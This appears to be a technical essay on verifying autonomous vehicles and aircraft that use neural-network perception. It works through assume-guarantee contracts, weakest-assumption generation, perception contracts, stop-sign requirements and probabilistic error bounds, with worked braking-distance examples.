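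Induction also has a practical weakness when one component is a neural network: after a single estimate outside the tolerance, neither contract guarantees anything. The planner's contract should therefore guarantee moderate motion even when the network makes the errors its specification allows, such as one bad estimate in any five.

### Why "eventually" is harder

The argument about a first moment works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but it can fail for properties that require something good to happen eventually.

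Suppose a car has stopped in front of an object that may be a plastic bag. The network's contract is that it eventually identifies the object if the car eventually moves closer. The planner's contract is that the car eventually moves closer if the network eventually identifies the object. If the car stays stopped forever, both contracts hold. There is also no first moment at which either component failed, because at every moment both could still act later.

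Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property, because a component that misses the deadline violates the requirement at a definite moment. A deadline alone does not solve the problem. If the network must identify the object within a second of the car moving, and the car must move within a second of the identification, the car can still remain stopped forever. One component has to act without waiting for the other. For example, the planner could make the car creep forward after five seconds, even without an identification.

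Another solution is to find a quantity that must keep falling until the system reaches its goal. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a quantity to show that two controllers will bring a pendulum upright and keep it there. A slow planner computes a path for the pendulum, and a fast tracking controller makes the pendulum follow it. The planner guarantees that each new path has a lower cost than the last until the cost reaches zero. The set of possible costs contains no endless decreasing sequence, so the cost must reach zero after finitely many paths.

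The pendulum also has a circular dependency. The tracking controller assumes that each new path starts close to the pendulum's current position and speed, but this is true only if the controller followed the previous path well. Incer and colleagues prove the assumption by induction from one path to the next. The induction works if

e_track + e_jump + D_x(T₁ + T₂) + e_clock ≤ e_start.

Here e_track is the error in following a path, e_jump is the gap between one path and the next, D_x is how fast the pendulum's state can change, T₁ and T₂ are the maximum ages of the data that the two controllers read from each other, and e_clock allows for irregular clocks. The tolerance for the start of a new path, e_start, must be at least as large as the sum. As in the braking calculation, several teams share this tolerance, and one team exceeding its share can invalidate another team's assumption.

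### How a correct composition can mislead

Any component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. For example, every network satisfies a contract that assumes noise-free images, because no camera produces them. Two reasonable assumptions can also conflict. If one camera's contract assumes full-beam headlights and another's assumes dipped headlights, each supplier can prove its own part correct, but the car can never satisfy both assumptions at night.

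Checking that each assumption follows from the system's assumption will reveal this, as long as the system's assumption describes real roads. A further safeguard is to search recorded drives for periods when all the assumptions hold at once. If there are hardly any, the proof applies to little of the car's actual use.

Contracts for neural networks are especially prone to this problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose dividing a network's training inputs into clusters, then proving that the network gives every input in the region around a cluster the same correct label. They would use the results as the network's contract in an emergency-braking system that must stop for red traffic lights. They tested the method on a collision-avoidance network for drones, and proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong answers. That network takes only five numbers as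 input. It is unclear how often a new camera image would fall inside a verified region. The braking contract does not cover images outside these regions, so the researchers say the car also needs a monitor that detects such images and triggers a fail-safe action.

Another danger is that two teams use the same name for different quantities. In the formal theory, components connect through variables with the same name. If the network's contract has an output called "distance" and the controller's has an input called "distance", the composition treats them as one quantity. But the perception team may measure from the camera behind the windscreen, while the controller team measures from the front bumper. If the camera sits 2 m behind the bumper, the controller brakes 2 m too late, which removes the safety margin. The proof is still logically valid, but it assumes that both teams measure from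 the same point.

A report's time stamp causes similar confusion because it could refer to when the camera took the image or when the network finished processing it. At 20 m/s, a 0.2 s gap between the two is a 4 m difference in position. Incer and colleagues developed a logic in which each component's contract refers to that component's own clock, with explicit rules for how old data from another clock may be. This gives "now" and "next" a fixed meaning for each component.

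Using one name for a true quantity and its estimate is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. Pinto and colleagues write x for the aircraft's actual position and x̂ for the system's estimate of it. Safety requirements concern x, but the software that makes decisions can use only x̂. If an engineer writes x where x̂ is meant, the proof rests on an unstated assumption that perception is perfect.

A composition can fail because its components share resources, even when every term in their contracts is clear. Suppose the network and the planner each meet their deadlines when tested separately, but each needs 60% of the same processor. They cannot both meet their deadlines when they run together. Neither contract mentions the other program, so composing the contracts does not reveal the conflict. The delay could then rise from 0.5 s to 0.7 s in heavy traffic, when there are many objects to process.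 The trigger distance on a dry road would grow by 4 m, to 49.3 m, and the controller's threshold of 48.3 m would be too low. Memory, electrical power and cooling can cause the same kind of conflict.

The remedy is to give the shared resource its own contract, like the row for the computer and data links in the braking example. The pendulum study does this for timing. When Incer and colleagues delayed each new path in a simulation by twice the planner's shortest cycle, the inequality above no longer held and the pendulum left its permitted range. They point out that a planner always needs some time to compute, but designers often ignore this delay.

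### A driving system built from contracts

*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Marius Bozga and Joseph Sifakis, 2024) applies these ideas to a whole autopilot, constructing it so that its safety follows from the safety of its parts. The paper divides driving into three types of situation, each with its own rule-based policy: following a road, merging into another road or lane, and crossing a junction. When merging or crossing, a car approaches cautiously enough that it can still stop, and goes ahead only when a clearance condition holds.

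The policies need little information about the car. One function gives the distance B(v) that the car needs to stop from speed v, and another gives the speed changes it can make in one time step. Bozga and Sifakis describe these functions and their properties as a kind of contract between the autopilot and the systems that brake and steer.

To merge in front of another car, for example, the autopilot checks that

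V × t + B(V) ≤ d,

where V is the speed limit on the other road, t is the time the autopilot needs to get past the merging point, and d is the other car's distance from that point. Suppose V is 20 m/s and t is 4 s. The other car could cover 80 m in that time, and at 6 m/s² it would need another 33.3 m to stop, so it must be at least 113.3 m away. If the autopilot detects no car, it has to assume that one is approaching at the speed limit from just beyond its range of vision.

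The safety proof is an induction over time steps. Each car is allowed to move within a free space ahead of it. In a safe state, these spaces do not overlap and every car can stop within its own. The proof shows that one step from any safe state leads to another safe state, for any number of cars and any map that meets the conditions. Each car depends on the others to stay within their spaces, so the reasoning is circular, as it is for the network and the planner, and induction makes it valid for the same reason.

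All the cars in the proof follow the policies. Some assumption about the other cars is unavoidable, and Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, call it "ill-posed" to ask for guarantees about one car without any. But this assumption is far from ordinary traffic, where people speed and change lanes without signalling. The only obstacles in the model are vehicles and traffic signals, so the theorem also does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

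Other conditions are that junctions and merging points have stretches of road between them, speed limits do not rise on the way to a junction, and the time step is short enough, at most 0.2 s in one example. The theorem guarantees that the cars do not collide, but not that they arrive. With a detector that covers only 76.8 m in each direction, like the default one in Autoware, the car in the merging example could never rule out an approaching vehicle at 113.3 m, so it would wait at the junction forever.

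Bozga and Sifakis's largest assumption is that a separate module has solved perception. The module must supply a map with the position and speed of every relevant obstacle within the range of vision. The limit of vision must also never move back towards the car, and the whole junction must be visible from a car at its entrance. A patch of fog or a lorry that pulls in front of the camera can break these conditions.

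Position errors are fairly easy to add to the construction. If every reported position is within 3 m of the true one, the autopilot can shorten its free space by 3 m, just as the emergency brake adds 3 m to its threshold. A vehicle that the network misses is much harder to allow for, because the autopilot may calculate a free space that runs through it. Bozga and Sifakis had not yet tested the method in simulation when they published it in 2024. Before the method could support a safety claim for a real car, the perception module would need a contract that limits both how late it may report a vehicle and how far off the reported position may be.

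## Deriving the requirement on the learned component from the rest of the system

The braking calculation went from a limit on the network's error to the behaviour of the whole car. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, as Seshia and colleagues suggest, by holding Φ, the controller and the brakes fixed and calculating which distance reports would let the car stop in time.

For the camera-only emergency brake, this gives a much weaker requirement than the contract did. At 20 m/s the car has to react to the first image taken after the true distance falls to 45.3 m, and the controller brakes at any report of 48.3 m or less. Φ therefore holds if the report from that image, or from any earlier one, is at most 48.3 m. A report that is 10 m too low cannot violate Φ, because the car only stops sooner. Reports after braking begins do not matter either, since the controller keeps braking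 regardless. A network could break the 3 m limit many times on one approach without violating Φ. The separate limit on needless braking would have to rule out reports that are far too low.

### Computing the weakest assumption

The weakest assumption is the requirement that rules out every unsafe network and no safe one. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes it for an aircraft that taxis by camera. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line of the taxiway and its angle to that line. The controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

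The researchers divide the system into a conventional half, which contains the controller and the aircraft's motion, and a perception half, which contains the camera and the network. Only the aircraft's true states and the network's estimates pass between them. They model the conventional half as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states joined by steps, each labelled with an event such as the arrival of an estimate. They first check that this half is safe when every estimate is correct, since a failure here would come from the controller. The algorithm then has five steps.

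1. *Build the error model.* Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and add an error state that the model enters when the aircraft breaks a safety property. Hide events that do not cross between the halves, such as steering commands.
2. *Propagate errors backwards.* Suppose the aircraft is at the left edge and a wrong estimate has just made the controller steer left. The next movement takes the aircraft off the taxiway, and no later estimate can prevent it. The algorithm therefore counts the situation before the movement as an error too. After this step, every path into the error state ends with an estimate, which is the one event that the network controls.
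3. *Make the model deterministic.* The same sequence of visible events can lead to several states, because the hidden events may differ. The algorithm merges these states and treats the result as an error if any one of them is. The model now accepts a sequence only if it is safe in every case.
4. *Complete the model.* Some sequences can never occur in the conventional half. The algorithm sends them to an extra state with no restrictions, as there is no reason to forbid them.
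5. *Remove the error state*, along with every step that leads to it. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the perception half satisfies this assumption exactly when the whole system satisfies the safety property.

The derived requirement allows some outputs that an ordinary test would count as errors. In the simplest model, the aircraft's position and heading each fall into one of three bands, so the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine outputs are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. One of these wrongly places the aircraft in the middle band, and another gives the wrong heading.

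The researchers extract a condition like this for each true state from which a wrong estimate could lead to an error. Together, the conditions are somewhat stricter than the assumption, but developers can test them on single images instead of whole journeys. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industrial partner uses the conditions to help work out requirements for networks.

### When the car cannot observe the true state

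Each of these conditions specifies what the network may output when the aircraft is at a given position. Developers can check the conditions in a simulator, where they know the true position, but not in service, where the network is needed to estimate it.

The researchers therefore compute a second assumption, defined only over the estimates. For the simplest model, the conventional half has 99 states and this assumption has 7. With 101 position bands, the network has 303 possible outputs and the conventional half has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 states. A laptop computed it in 81.5 seconds. Leaving out the true state makes the requirement stricter, because a sequence of estimates must now be safe whatever the true states are.

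This works for the taxiing model because the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and each command moves it in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands and therefore where the aircraft is. A car has no such starting point. If the network reports a clear road for five seconds, the road may be empty, or there may be an obstacle 46 m ahead that the network has missed. An assumption based on the reports alone would have to forbid five seconds of clear-road reports, so the car could hardly drive at all. To do better, engineers need a second source such as radar, or have to test the network against known distances before the car goes into service.

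Even for the aircraft, the stricter assumption is hard to satisfy. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using it to monitor the network, but in their probabilistic analysis the chance of at least one violation approached 1 as the journey grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

The proof covers only the conventional half of the system. It relies on the assumption about the camera and network, and on a model in which the aircraft shifts by at most one position band per step. The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, so support for it depends on tests or monitoring.

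### Fitting a contract to the network's real errors

A weakest assumption does not depend on the network that engineers have, so it may require something that no available network can deliver. Perception contracts, developed by Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, use data from the real network. As in the cruise-control study by Miao, Darir and Mitra, the network's outputs must stay within a permitted set for each true state (conformance), and the car must be safe whenever they do (correctness).

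Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built an early version for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane with the network LaneNet. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into small cells and constructed a permitted set of outputs for each cell. They first located the set's centre by running the network on at least 300 simulated images and fitting a linear formula to its typical output, including any consistent bias. They then used a solver to find the nearest output that would make the controller steer further off course, and sized the set to stop just short of it.

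They then replaced the network with these sets in the C code for the controller and the car's motion. CBMC, a program that checks C code, confirmed that any output from the sets kept the tracking error from growing. The contract is therefore correct by construction, but the real network does not always stay within it. With the finest grid, it did so more than 90% of the time in several cells, but close to 0% of the time near the middle of the lane, where the car is already on course and almost any mistake by the network slightly increases the tracking error.

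Hsieh and colleagues regard the gap in the middle as a minor problem because a centred car is in little danger. That seems reasonable in practice, but the proof is weakest where a car that keeps to its lane well spends most of its time. They also warn against treating the share of conforming outputs as the probability that the car is safe, because the share depends on which images the testers chose, and those images may not match what the car encounters.

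*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses data to determine the size of the sets as well, and adjusts the operating conditions until the proof succeeds. Its main example is an aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 km away from the runway. The algorithm fits a contract that covers a chosen share of the network's outputs, then calculates every state the aircraft could reach if perception returned anything in the contract. If all these states are within the permitted approach path, the proof is complete. If the aircraft would certainly leave the path, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If neither is the case, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which perception performs worst, and tries again.

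After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found an irregularly shaped set of lighting conditions for which the proof succeeded. The set excluded some conditions with normal background light, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings, and included some with dim background light, because the sun supplied the missing light. An operational design domain (ODD) that gave only a minimum brightness would wrongly allow the conditions with glare and rule out the dim ones where the proof succeeded.

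Conformance was 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. A standard inequality limits how far such a count can mislead. With n independent samples, the true share p and the measured share p̂ satisfy

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001 the subtraction is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share should be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that played no part in fitting the contract. On 30 fresh simulated landings, the share was 98.6%.

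The proof, however, holds only if every estimate falls within the contract. If 7.6% fall outside it and ten estimates arrive every second, one falls outside every 1.3 seconds on average, and after the first one the theorem no longer guarantees anything. In simulation, all 30 landings under the accepted lighting still stayed on the approach path, although one left the set of states calculated in the proof. Under the rejected lighting, 8 of 10 landings failed. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with a racing drone. Its perception was much less reliable, and only 72.4% of estimates fell within the contract, but all 20 flights in accepted conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 in rejected conditions failed. The method seems to be good at finding the conditions in which a system works, even where its formal guarantee does not apply.

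Miao and colleagues prove that their corrected cruise control stays safe if the network conforms to the contract. With perfect perception, all 54 of their simulated scenarios were safe, so the weak point is the contract rather than the controllers. A second neural network learned the contract from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the set it predicted contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The researchers expect any method that learns a contract from data to have the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues had reduced the corresponding error to below 0.2%, but their system was a quadcopter looking for one printed marker in a laboratory 6 m square.

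Proving conformance would mean reasoning about every image that a given state could produce. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes traditional verification tools as too computationally demanding for realistic networks and recommends approximating perception as a practical alternative. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) attempt a proof in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They construct a mapping from states to images whose outputs they can bound, and demonstrate it on benchmark control problems. The mapping covers geometric changes to an image, which would not include glare.

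Measured conformance also applies only while the images come from the same mix of conditions as the samples, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. To address this, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives a guarantee from sampled runs, then validates it offline for the setting in which the system will operate. For a car, that could mean repeating the count with recordings from each new city before the service opens there.

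### Finding where a perception error would matter

Dreossi and colleagues look for failures instead of proofs, and they use the conventional parts to decide where to look. In their simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. A radar gives exact distances within 30 m. Beyond that range, the car relies on a neural network to detect the vehicle in camera images.

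They simulate every combination of speed and distance twice, once with a network that is always right and once with a network that is always wrong. Better perception would not help if the car collides even with the perfect network, and perception errors are harmless if it stops even with the one that is always wrong. In the remaining combinations, called the region of uncertainty, the outcome depends on the network, so the researchers search only that region for images that the network gets wrong.

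They generate these images by varying the other vehicle's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. One of the networks, AlexNet, missed a vehicle in the middle of the road in a fairly dark image. At 25 mph from 40 m, this error led to a collision. From 45 m at the same speed, the car stopped with more than 7 m to spare despite a missed vehicle. Another network, Inception-v3, made an isolated error at a distance of about 5 m. This had no effect on braking because the radar covers that range, although a perception team would probably record it as a serious defect.

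The same reasoning can simplify the requirement for the emergency brake. Suppose engineers add a radar that reliably detects the obstacle within 30 m. With a total delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28.3 m to stop with the 2 m margin. The radar alone is then enough, so Φ holds even if the network misses the obstacle in the camera images. At 16 m/s the car needs 31.3 m and at 20 m/s it needs 45.3 m, so at these speeds it needs the camera to start braking in time. The network's requirement should therefore focus on speeds above about 15.5 m/s and distances of 30 m or more, where the radar no longer helps.

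This division is valid only if the assumptions about the other parts hold. If the radar can miss a pedestrian, or a later model of the car has no radar, errors that used to be harmless can cause collisions. The search also proves nothing about untested images. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the method could provide proofs if a verifier handled the two extreme networks and a systematic procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty, but they left this to future work.

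Their second experiment shows that a network's accuracy is a poor measure of how well the system brakes. A network trained to recognise cows on the road classified 95% of its validation images correctly. When the researchers ran the braking system with the misclassified images they had found, most of those images led to a collision.

### A stop-sign requirement derived by hand

Engineers can also derive a network's requirement without a special algorithm. Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The AI system prepares camera images, draws a box around each traffic sign and classifies it. An object database outside the AI system combines the results from successive frames with other information and locates the signs.

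| Level | Requirement | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | Signs |
| Network | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m | Frames |
| Network | Report no stop sign where there is none, with a probability above 99% per frame | Frames |
| Network | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position | Metres |
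| Machine learning | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | A combined score |

Each row should follow from the one above by analysis. The vehicle's allowance and the number of signs along 1,000 miles give the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many detections the car needs, while its speed and brakes determine how early it needs them. Hawkins does not specify the vehicle-level number, so nobody can recalculate the 95% from it.

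For the derivation to work, any network that meets the lower requirements must also meet the higher ones. This can fail. Suppose, for example, that a car passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one of them. It travels at 20 m/s and its camera takes 10 frames a second, so each sign is within 80 m for 4 seconds, or 40 frames.

Two networks can each detect signs in 95% of frames but miss different numbers of signs. The first misses each sign in two scattered frames out of 40, so the car still receives 38 detections of every sign. The second detects 19 of every 20 signs in all 40 frames but never detects the twentieth, perhaps because a branch hides part of it. With this network, the car drives past five undetected signs in 1,000 miles, five times its allowance.

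Counting frames also gives too much weight to the easiest ones. A car that waits at a stop sign for 10 seconds adds 100 frames in which the sign is large and clear, more than twice as many as the whole approach. A better requirement would count approaches and specify when the network must detect the sign. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 67 m, which leaves 13 m, or about six frames, to confirm the sign. The requirement could therefore be that the network detects the sign in three of the first six frames within 80 m in at least 99 of 100 approaches.

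### False signs and the tracker

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Its original wording is that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The more natural reading allows a false detection in up to 1% of frames, but the wording could also mean that no false detection may have a confidence above 99%. Under the first reading, at 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the network could report about 360 false stop signs an hour.

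No car could brake for all of these false detections, so the requirement makes sense only if the tracker in the object database filters them out. Suppose the tracker accepts a sign after three consecutive detections. If false detections were independent, the probability of three in a row starting at any given frame would be one in a million, or about once in 28 hours of driving.

False detections are unlikely to be independent, however, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will still resemble one in the next. The same 360 frames could come from nine boards, each in view for 4 seconds. The tracker would accept all nine, and the car would brake for a false sign about every seven minutes. That is about 250 times as many false stops as with independent errors, although the network's false-detection rate is 1% in both cases.

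The tracker must therefore be inside the boundary of the system under verification. A verifier who checks only the network's output can confirm the 1% but cannot tell whether the car will brake for no reason once a day or nine times an hour. Hawkins mentions that the vehicle could also use GPS to judge whether a stop sign is likely at its location. That would help with advertising boards, but the argument would then depend on the map as well.

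### Whether the precision score is enough

Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the network finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are real signs. Average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall produced by changing the confidence threshold, and the mean is usually taken over several classes of object. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the hand-drawn box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

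Hawkins says developers still have to justify the 0.90 threshold against the three requirements on the network. There are good reasons to doubt that they could.

- *Missed signs.* A network that finds 90% of signs, with no false detections, and never finds the rest has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although the requirement above asks for 95%.
- *False signs.* The score covers all confidence thresholds, whereas the car uses one. It also depends on the test images. If every image contains a sign, the score reveals nothing about how often the network reports signs on an empty road.
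- *Position.* The score measures overlap in pixels, not distance in metres. Suppose a sign 0.75 m wide appears 9.4 pixels wide at 80 m. If the network's box is one pixel too small in each direction, the overlap is still about 80%, well above the common threshold of 50%. A program that estimates distance from the width of the box would place the sign at almost 90 m, an error of more than 9 m where the requirement allows 1.2 m.

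The proposed check on position is also backwards. Hawkins asks developers to show that a detection that fails the overlap test also violates the distance requirement, which would show that the test is not unnecessarily strict. To show that the test is strict enough, they need to show the converse, that any detection that violates the distance requirement also fails the overlap test.

The same doubt affects the limits that developers report back to the vehicle team. In the example, the chosen network kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale, and Hawkins suggests that the vehicle team could respond to such a finding by restricting driving in fog. But the score falls below its threshold at 0.5, while the car may start missing stop signs in thinner haze or only in thicker haze.

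Mean average precision is still useful for comparing candidate networks, and Hawkins uses it for that too. To decide whether the chosen network is good enough for the car, developers should run it together with the tracker. They can then count the approaches to a stop sign in which the tracker confirms the sign too late, count the false signs it confirms per hour, and compare both figures with what the vehicle can tolerate.

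## Combining component error rates into a bound for the whole

A real camera network sometimes exceeds the 3 m limit in its contract, so engineers need to work out how often the whole car succeeds. They can treat perception as a source of random errors and trace their effects step by step, or they can attach a probability to each component's contract and combine the probabilities.

### A table of errors for each true state

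The step-by-step method replaces the camera and the network with a table. Engineers sort a set of test images by the true state of the vehicle when the camera took them, then count the network's answers. For a true state s and an estimate y, the table contains

α(s, y) = (images from state s for which the network reports y) / (all images from state s).

Nobody has to describe the lens or the layers of the network, so the method works for networks of any size. The controller and the vehicle's motion then determine what follows from each estimate. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is

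P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y),

where the sum covers every estimate y that makes the controller take the vehicle from s to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A program can follow the chain for as many steps as the journey lasts and add up the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) applied this to TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's network. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and counted a failure when the aircraft exceeded its limit of 8 m in position or 35 degrees in heading.

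Earlier work had put all the test images into one table. When Watson and colleagues separated them by lighting, the network's heading estimate was correct in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The kind of error also changed with the lighting. For dark images taken on the centre line with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct state 499 times, but 621 times it indicated that the aircraft had turned to one side, always the same one, so a controller that uses those estimates keeps steering the same way.

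The researchers then calculated the risk over two stretches of 20 steps each. They assumed that the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise starts in the least favourable position.

| Lighting in the first and second stretch | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
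| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and only slightly more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator who relied on it might ground the aircraft in good light, or let it taxi in the dark after greatly underestimating the risk. Pooling also means modelling the lighting as a new random draw at every step, although in practice darkness persists from one step to the next.

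Operators often don't know in advance how the lighting will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's state with two properties. From any state distribution that meets the condition, one stretch fails with a probability of at most ε, whatever the lighting. The aircraft that survive the stretch meet the condition again. After k stretches in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

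1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In constant bright light, the researchers could prove this with ε = 0.01, which allows a failure probability of up to 9.6% after ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used ε = 0.306, which raises the limit to 97%. The 97% bound is correct but useless for deciding whether to taxi. They advise taking their high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models of the aircraft are so simplified.

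Their second example, a simulated model racing car with a lidar, has separate tables for left turns, right turns and straights. The worst-case probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns in a row, 6.9% for four right turns and zero for four straights. The car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit, though they assume the controller always has the correct segment type.

### Errors that persist, and tables with too little data

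A Markov chain of this kind treats errors at different steps as independent, so it underestimates the risk from persistent errors like those in the stop-sign example. Suppose the emergency brake works as long as the network detects the obstacle in at least one of three consecutive images, and the network misses it in 10% of images. The chain gives a probability of three misses of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But if the network never recognises 1% of obstacles, perhaps because of their colour, and the overall miss rate is still 10%, the brake fails in slightly more than 1 in 100 approaches.

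Separate tables for familiar and unfamiliar colours would correct the calculation, provided that engineers had thought of colour as a condition.

The entries in a table are uncertain as well. If the network makes no mistakes in 100 images from one state, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Each state also covers a range of situations. If a network detects 99% of obstacles at 40 m and 91% at 50 m, a single entry for that range would be about 95%, which is too high for a car that has to decide at 50 m.

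In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) deal with both problems by giving each entry a range instead of a single value. They calculate how far the true rate could lie from the measured one, and use a statistical curve to estimate how detection changes within each state. The verification program then uses the least favourable values in every range. They prove that, with high probability, the result does not overstate the system's safety.

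They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, including a version in which the object detector YOLO11 processed images from the driving simulator CARLA. Their estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler methods. Scarbro and colleagues instead extend the table to perception that outputs a set of possible states, as in conformal prediction. Their table contains the probability of each set for every true state.

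### Contracts with a probability attached

A Markov chain needs a finite list of states, which becomes very long for a car in traffic. Contracts avoid this because engineers can examine each component separately and combine only the results. A probabilistic contract states that

P(A ⇒ G) ≥ p,

meaning that in at least a share p of scenes, the guarantee G holds or the assumption A does not. This definition needs care. If a network's contract assumes daylight, only 10% of the scenes are in daylight and the network fails in a tenth of those, the contract still holds in 99% of scenes.

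Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool of the same name that combines such contracts. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and later revised it. Theories of probabilistic contracts already existed, but the tool also collects the evidence for each contract and produces a safety argument that a computer can check. Engineers describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. The tool accepts three types of evidence:

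- *Tests.* The tool simulates a chosen number of random scenes, counts how often the contract holds, and calculates a lower limit for the true share.
- *Proofs.* The user supplies a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. If the checker accepts it, the contract has a probability of 1.
- *Assumptions.* The user enters a probability and a confidence directly, for example from a manufacturer's data.

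If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The formula adds the components' maximum failure rates. In the paper's braking example, the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of scenes and the brakes work as specified in at least 99%. Perception therefore fails in at most 4.41% of scenes and the brakes fail in at most 1%, so either fails in at most 5.41% and both work in at least 94.59%. This bound holds however the failures are related, because it allows for the worst case, in which the two never occur in the same scene.

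Each limit has a confidence of 99.9%, which means that the procedure gives too high a figure at most once in 1,000 uses, for instance because the random scenes happened to be easy. The combined figure relies on both limits being right. Vin and colleagues assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent, so the confidence is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Without that assumption, adding the two 0.1% chances of error still leaves a confidence of at least 99.8%.

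The same addition lets engineers divide a permitted failure rate among suppliers. If the emergency braking system may fail in 10 of 100,000 approaches and a proof covers the controller, the network could be allowed 8 of those failures, and the computer and the brakes one each. But all the rates must refer to the same mixture of approaches. A brake failure rate from mostly dry roads cannot correctly be added to a network failure rate from mostly wet ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* requires more generally that engineers who combine probabilistic guarantees carry along the assumptions about inputs, the accuracy of the models and the statistics.

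### The median of three distances

The braking system in the paper has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. A small program takes the median, or middle value, of their three distance readings. The median is accurate whenever at least two of the readings are.

Suppose the true distance is 40 m, and the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of it, with readings of 39.9 m and 40.1 m. There are three possibilities for the camera:

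- If its reading is below 39.9 m, the median is 39.9 m.
- If its reading is above 40.1 m, the median is 40.1 m.
- If its reading lies between the two, it is the median itself, and it is accurate too.

The camera could therefore report 5 m or 500 m without pushing the median outside the permitted range. For these scenes, nobody has to specify or verify the learned component. A mean could leave that range, since a camera reading of 500 m would raise it to about 193 m.

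The proof applies when two accurate readings are available. In the example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenes. The proof covers those scenes without any simulation, so the tool can use all its computing time on the other 65%, where the result may depend on the camera.

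### Results for a braking system and a drone

Vin and colleagues set out to verify that the car always stays more than 5 m behind the car ahead. After 8 hours of simulation, their combined method showed with 99.8% confidence that this holds in at least 94.59% of scenes. Their baseline tested the whole perception system without using the sensor guarantees, and made the same assumption about the brakes. It reached 91.55% in the same time and at the same confidence. The combined method passed 91.55% within 15 minutes.

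Only about half a percentage point of the gain comes from a smaller statistical margin. The rest comes from measured perception accuracy, which was 93.88% in the baseline and 96.43% when the proof covered part of the scenes. Both runs used the same Scenic program, so the two averages should be close. With more than 3,500 simulated scenes in each run, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

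The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have failed to meet its guarantee in conditions where the proof relies on it. A direct test would count these failures, which are assumed to be impossible in the proof. Engineers who use this method should probably also simulate a sample of the scenes that the proof covers.

The example leaves out much of what makes a real camera network hard to verify. The "learned" camera's output was the true distance plus a little random noise, with no neural network or images. The 99% figure for the brakes was assumed, and it capped the result at 99% even with perfect perception. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator, and the researchers leave the gap between simulation and road to future work. Even in the simulator, a bound of 94.59% allows for failure in up to about 1 in 18 scenes.

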